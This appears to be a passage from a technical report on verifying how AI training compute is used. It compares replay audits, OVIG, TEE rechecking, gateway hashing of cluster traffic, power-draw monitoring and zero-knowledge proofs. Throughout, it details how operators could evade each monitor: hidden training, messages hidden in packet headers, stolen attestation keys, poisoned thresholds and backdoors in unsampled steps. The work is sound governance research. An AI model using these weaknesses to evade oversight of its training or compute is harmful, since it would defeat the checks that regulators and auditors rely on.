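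The auditor's weights then match the trainer's exactly, so the two can compare hashes. If the final hashes differ, a binary search through the earlier ones finds the first step on which they disagree. For the example run, the search would take about 18 comparisons. However, the method requires the auditor to repeat the whole run. It was tested on an image model with 23 million parameters and a language model with 117 million. Today's large runs mostly use numbers of 16 bits or fewer, so switching to 64-bit arithmetic would make them far too slow.

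An auditor with the same model of GPU as the operator can take the simpler approach of fixing the order of the arithmetic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that this slowed the training of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s by 1.6 to 8.2%. Tensor parallelism is harder to control. The available deterministic settings cut the communication speed of its large exchanges by 64 to 89%, and the software proposed to fix this has not been written yet.

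### Accepting small differences

*OVIG* tolerates small differences and tries to distinguish them from cheating. Before the run, the model's owner trains briefly on several types of GPU to measure how far honest results drift apart. A committee later checks each sampled interval as follows:

1. A committee member loads the provider's starting state and repeats the training to the end of the interval.
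2. The member computes one gradient from the resulting weights and another from the provider's weights, using the same batch for both.
3. The member compares the two gradients number by number and calculates 23 percentiles of the differences.
4. The interval fails if any percentile exceeds the limit from the earlier measurements, multiplied by three for safety.

A single average could hide a large change to a few weights, which is why the check uses so many percentiles.

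The limits came from ten types of GPU, nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD. Even before they were tripled, the limits rejected at most 0.43% of honest steps in any test. The tripled limits rejected at most 1.1%, when limits measured on one dataset were applied to another. The check caught every interval in which the provider skipped a tenth of the batch, reused an old gradient, lowered the precision or altered the input.

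In a harder test, the attacker knew the limits and pushed the model towards chosen wrong answers as strongly as the limits allowed. This attack changed 86% of the targeted predictions of a 4-billion-parameter language model when there was no check, but none when it had to stay within the limits. An older method, which measures the overall distance between two sets of weights, did much worse, and every attack succeeded when it checked the same model only every 2,000 steps.

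A five-member committee that audited 5% of a million-step run in intervals of 2,000 steps would add 14.3% to the run's computation. The estimate is for fine-tuning only 25 million of the model's parameters, so it doesn't establish the overhead for a two-trillion-parameter model or whether limits measured early in such a run would stay valid for 60 days. The protocol also doesn't cover attacks on the optimizer state, and it requires the provider to show the committee its weights and data.

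If the auditor replayed 5% of the example run's hours, or 72 intervals, a false rejection rate of 0.1% would create a 7% chance that at least one interval failed even if the provider was honest. The auditor should therefore repeat a failed interval on other hardware before accusing anyone. *OVIG* also relies on the provider losing a deposit if it gets caught, which might deter a company but probably not a state.

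### Rechecking the GPU during training

Replay can also happen during training. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* describes a design in which a CPU's TEE rechecks a sample of an untrusted GPU's work. The design is for differential privacy, which limits each training example's influence on an update and adds random noise. The noise makes the model less accurate, so a company might secretly leave it out.

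The TEE generates the noise itself, so the company can't skip it. The GPU limits each example's influence, and the TEE's checks cover that step too. In tests on language models, this system took 4.4 to 14.9% longer than ordinary private training on a GPU. Training entirely inside the CPU's TEE took 8.0 to 9.2 times as long.

The CPU and GPU also round differently, so the check has to allow small differences. A dishonest trainer could exploit this by making a small change at every step. The system therefore rejects large differences and keeps a running total of the smaller ones it finds. If the total exceeds a limit, the check fails.

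The sampling is meant to catch frequent cheating. In tests of three kinds of attack, false gradients at fewer than 50 steps (less than 1% of the steps in the language-model runs) gave the trainer little or no benefit. An auditor can't assume the same for ordinary training, which has no comparable limit on the influence of each example. Fifty steps of the example run would also give the trainer ample opportunity to insert a backdoor.

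With this method, the auditor doesn't have to trust the GPU's arithmetic but still has to trust the CPU's attestation key. An operator who stole the key with an attack like TEE.fail could claim to have done checks that it never ran.

### Hashing all traffic in and out

Replay tests declared work. To find undeclared work, an auditor can monitor what enters and leaves the data centre. In April 2026, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, an Oxford proposal, described a gateway device for every link between a data centre and the outside world. The device would process the traffic in four stages:

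1. It overwrites the parts of each packet's header that the sender could choose freely and changes the packet's timing, since an operator could hide a message in either.
2. It hashes the contents of the packet and sends only the hash to the auditor. The operator stores the contents.
3. The auditor later selects some hashes, and the operator sends the matching data to a secure facility.
4. The facility reruns the declared work to check that it produces the same data, without showing the data to the auditor's staff.

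The operator and the auditor don't need a chip that both trust. A passive splitter in the optical fibre gives the operator a copy of everything the auditor receives, so the operator can confirm that only hashes are leaving. The device also needs random numbers for the packet headers, and either side could hide messages in numbers it chose itself. To prevent this, each side commits to a number before revealing it, and the device combines the two.

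Cankaya and colleagues provide a specification but no test results from a working device. They estimate that a demonstration would take a small team of engineers a few months, with fairly cheap parts. Storage would be a larger expense in operation. A single 100-gigabit link running at full speed for 60 days would carry about 65 petabytes, and the operator would have to keep all of it for possible checks.

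The roster can't prevent an operator from training a checkpoint further on hidden machines, but the gateway would make this harder because the weights would have to leave and return through it. A 100-gigabit link can move the 4 terabytes of weights in a two-trillion-parameter model in just over five minutes, but the operator would later have to explain what that data was.

The gateway would not detect hidden training that stays inside the cluster, although the design makes it hard to take the results out. An operator could also send hidden instructions or data in, because prompts and training text can contain almost anything. Guards have to make sure nobody carries out a drive or installs a secret radio link. Cankaya and colleagues say that more taps on the internal network could capture the data passing between machines, and they plan to describe those taps separately.

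*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* combines network taps with replay. The taps collect evidence by default, and an isolated facility reruns randomly chosen parts of the work. Zero-knowledge proofs are the fallback if they mature enough to become the better choice.

### Measuring the supply current

The electrical current a GPU draws varies with its work, and a probe clamped around a supply cable can measure it without the operator's software. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded 930 five-second samples from an H200 running 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. The optimizer's update made training especially easy to recognise.

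A classifier like this needs examples of training, and an operator may disguise training in a way that none of the examples cover. In November 2026, Kimpson tested a method that learns only what the declared work looks like and flags anything else. The recordings cover 23.4 hours on one H200, which ran a language model with 168 million parameters. The declared work was reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle.

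| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Five-second samples of hidden training, under five methods of disguise | At least 99.9% flagged |
| Hidden training alternating with declared inference | All 188 episodes detected |
| Typical delay before the alarm | 3.0 seconds |
| False alarms in 8.8 hours of declared work | 1 |

These results depend on clean recordings of the declared work, some of which are used to set the threshold for an alarm. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the threshold, the monitor missed the best-hidden training completely and gave no sign of a fault. Recordings from a single day were also inadequate, since in a separate check the monitor flagged 29% of ordinary text generation from other days. Kimpson recommends that the auditor witness several recording sessions and occasionally test the monitor with training that is hard to distinguish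 from the declared work.

The example cluster's declared work is itself training, and Kimpson's tests don't show whether the monitor could distinguish one training run from another. If an operator ran the declared program on undeclared text, the current would probably look much the same. The method may be more useful for confirming that GPUs were idle when the operator said they were, which would help close the gaps in compute accounting.

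False alarms would also increase with the number of GPUs. At one per 8.8 hours for each GPU, the example cluster would produce about 8,400 an hour. That rate is based on only one alarm, so it isn't reliable, but even a rate a thousand times lower would give the auditor about 200 alarms a day to investigate. The study also didn't test disguises that adapt to the monitor, which a well-resourced operator would use.

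### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Replay usually requires the operator to show somebody its weights, code and text. With a zero-knowledge proof, the operator could show that a calculation was correct without revealing its inputs. The auditor would check the proof on an ordinary computer and wouldn't need to trust any of the operator's chips.

Proving a whole training run this way has been far too expensive. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that it would increase the computing cost about 500,000 times. Their proposal, published in June 2026, avoids most of this by proving only randomly chosen parts of the calculation:

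1. Before training, the operator commits to the model's architecture, the dataset and the initial weights.
2. At every step, the GPUs hash six sets of intermediate results from each layer of the model. Taps on the cables between servers hash the traffic.
3. The auditor chooses a step, and the operator repeats it on its own GPUs from saved weights.
4. The operator proves that randomly chosen results from the repeated step are correct and match the earlier hashes.

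The random choices save work because each number in a matrix product depends on only one row and one column, so the proof can check that number without repeating the entire multiplication. The taps are necessary because the operator could otherwise invent a consistent set of hashes for a calculation that never took place.

Earlier systems convert the model to whole-number arithmetic, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one the GPU performed. The proposal would check the GPU's actual 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic, which requires the operator to make training deterministic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their changes would add about 2 to 10% to the cost of training a 405-billion-parameter model, mostly for determinism. The estimate excludes the cost of producing the proofs.

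They think a working proof of concept could be ready in about 36 months, and they list 13 open problems. The first version would cover only dense models, in which every parameter handles every token, and would exclude mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning and training across several data centres. Its taps also can't observe NVLink traffic, which would hide a large share of the communication in the example cluster. Because the auditor checks only a sample of the steps, a single false join would probably go undetected here too.

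More conventional proofs have become faster, but the tests are still small. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a zero-knowledge proof of training for a 1.1-billion-parameter model. At a sequence length of 512 tokens, committing to the weights took 138 seconds, producing the proof took 53 seconds, and checking it took less than half a second. The test inputs were synthetic whole numbers. If every 512-token sequence needed its own 53-second proof, one prover would need about four months to cover one step's batch in the example run, even for this much smaller model.

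Anthropic's FlashProve, a research prototype released in November 2026, gives a better idea of how much computation proofs require for a large model. It proves which model produced a reply but doesn't cover training. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that producing the proofs took roughly 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as ordinary prompt processing. At the same ratio, proving the whole example run would occupy its cluster for 11 to 16 years. The real figure could be higher because training also includes calculating gradients and updating the weights.

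This overhead may fall quickly. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report on a meeting in May, describes rapid progress over the previous two years and calls real-time proofs of inference for frontier models increasingly plausible in the coming years. It also mentions work on proving how much computation a training run used.

The costs below come from different tests and estimates, so they aren't directly comparable.

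| Method | Gap in the attested record that it helps to close | Cost | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of 300 random steps | Valid signatures on false steps | 100 minutes of the full cluster if the starting states are saved | False steps are common, and the auditor may use the weights, code and text |
| *OVIG* | The same, when the auditor has different GPUs | 14.3% more computing, estimated for a small fine-tuning job with 5% audited | The limits stay valid, and most committee members are honest |
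| Rechecking in a CPU's TEE | No evidence that the GPU's arithmetic was correct | 4.4 to 14.9% more time in tests of private training | The CPU's key is safe, and a few false steps do little harm |
| Hashing outside traffic | Weights moving to or from unlisted machines | Up to 65 petabytes of storage per 100-gigabit link over 60 days | Every link has a gateway, and guards block other routes |
| Measuring supply current | Undeclared work on listed GPUs | Probes for the GPUs and an investigation after each alarm | The auditor has clean recordings of all declared work |
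| Zero-knowledge proof of sampled steps | False steps, when the operator won't reveal the weights or text | An estimated 2 to 10% during training, plus the proofs | Training is deterministic, and researchers solve the remaining problems |
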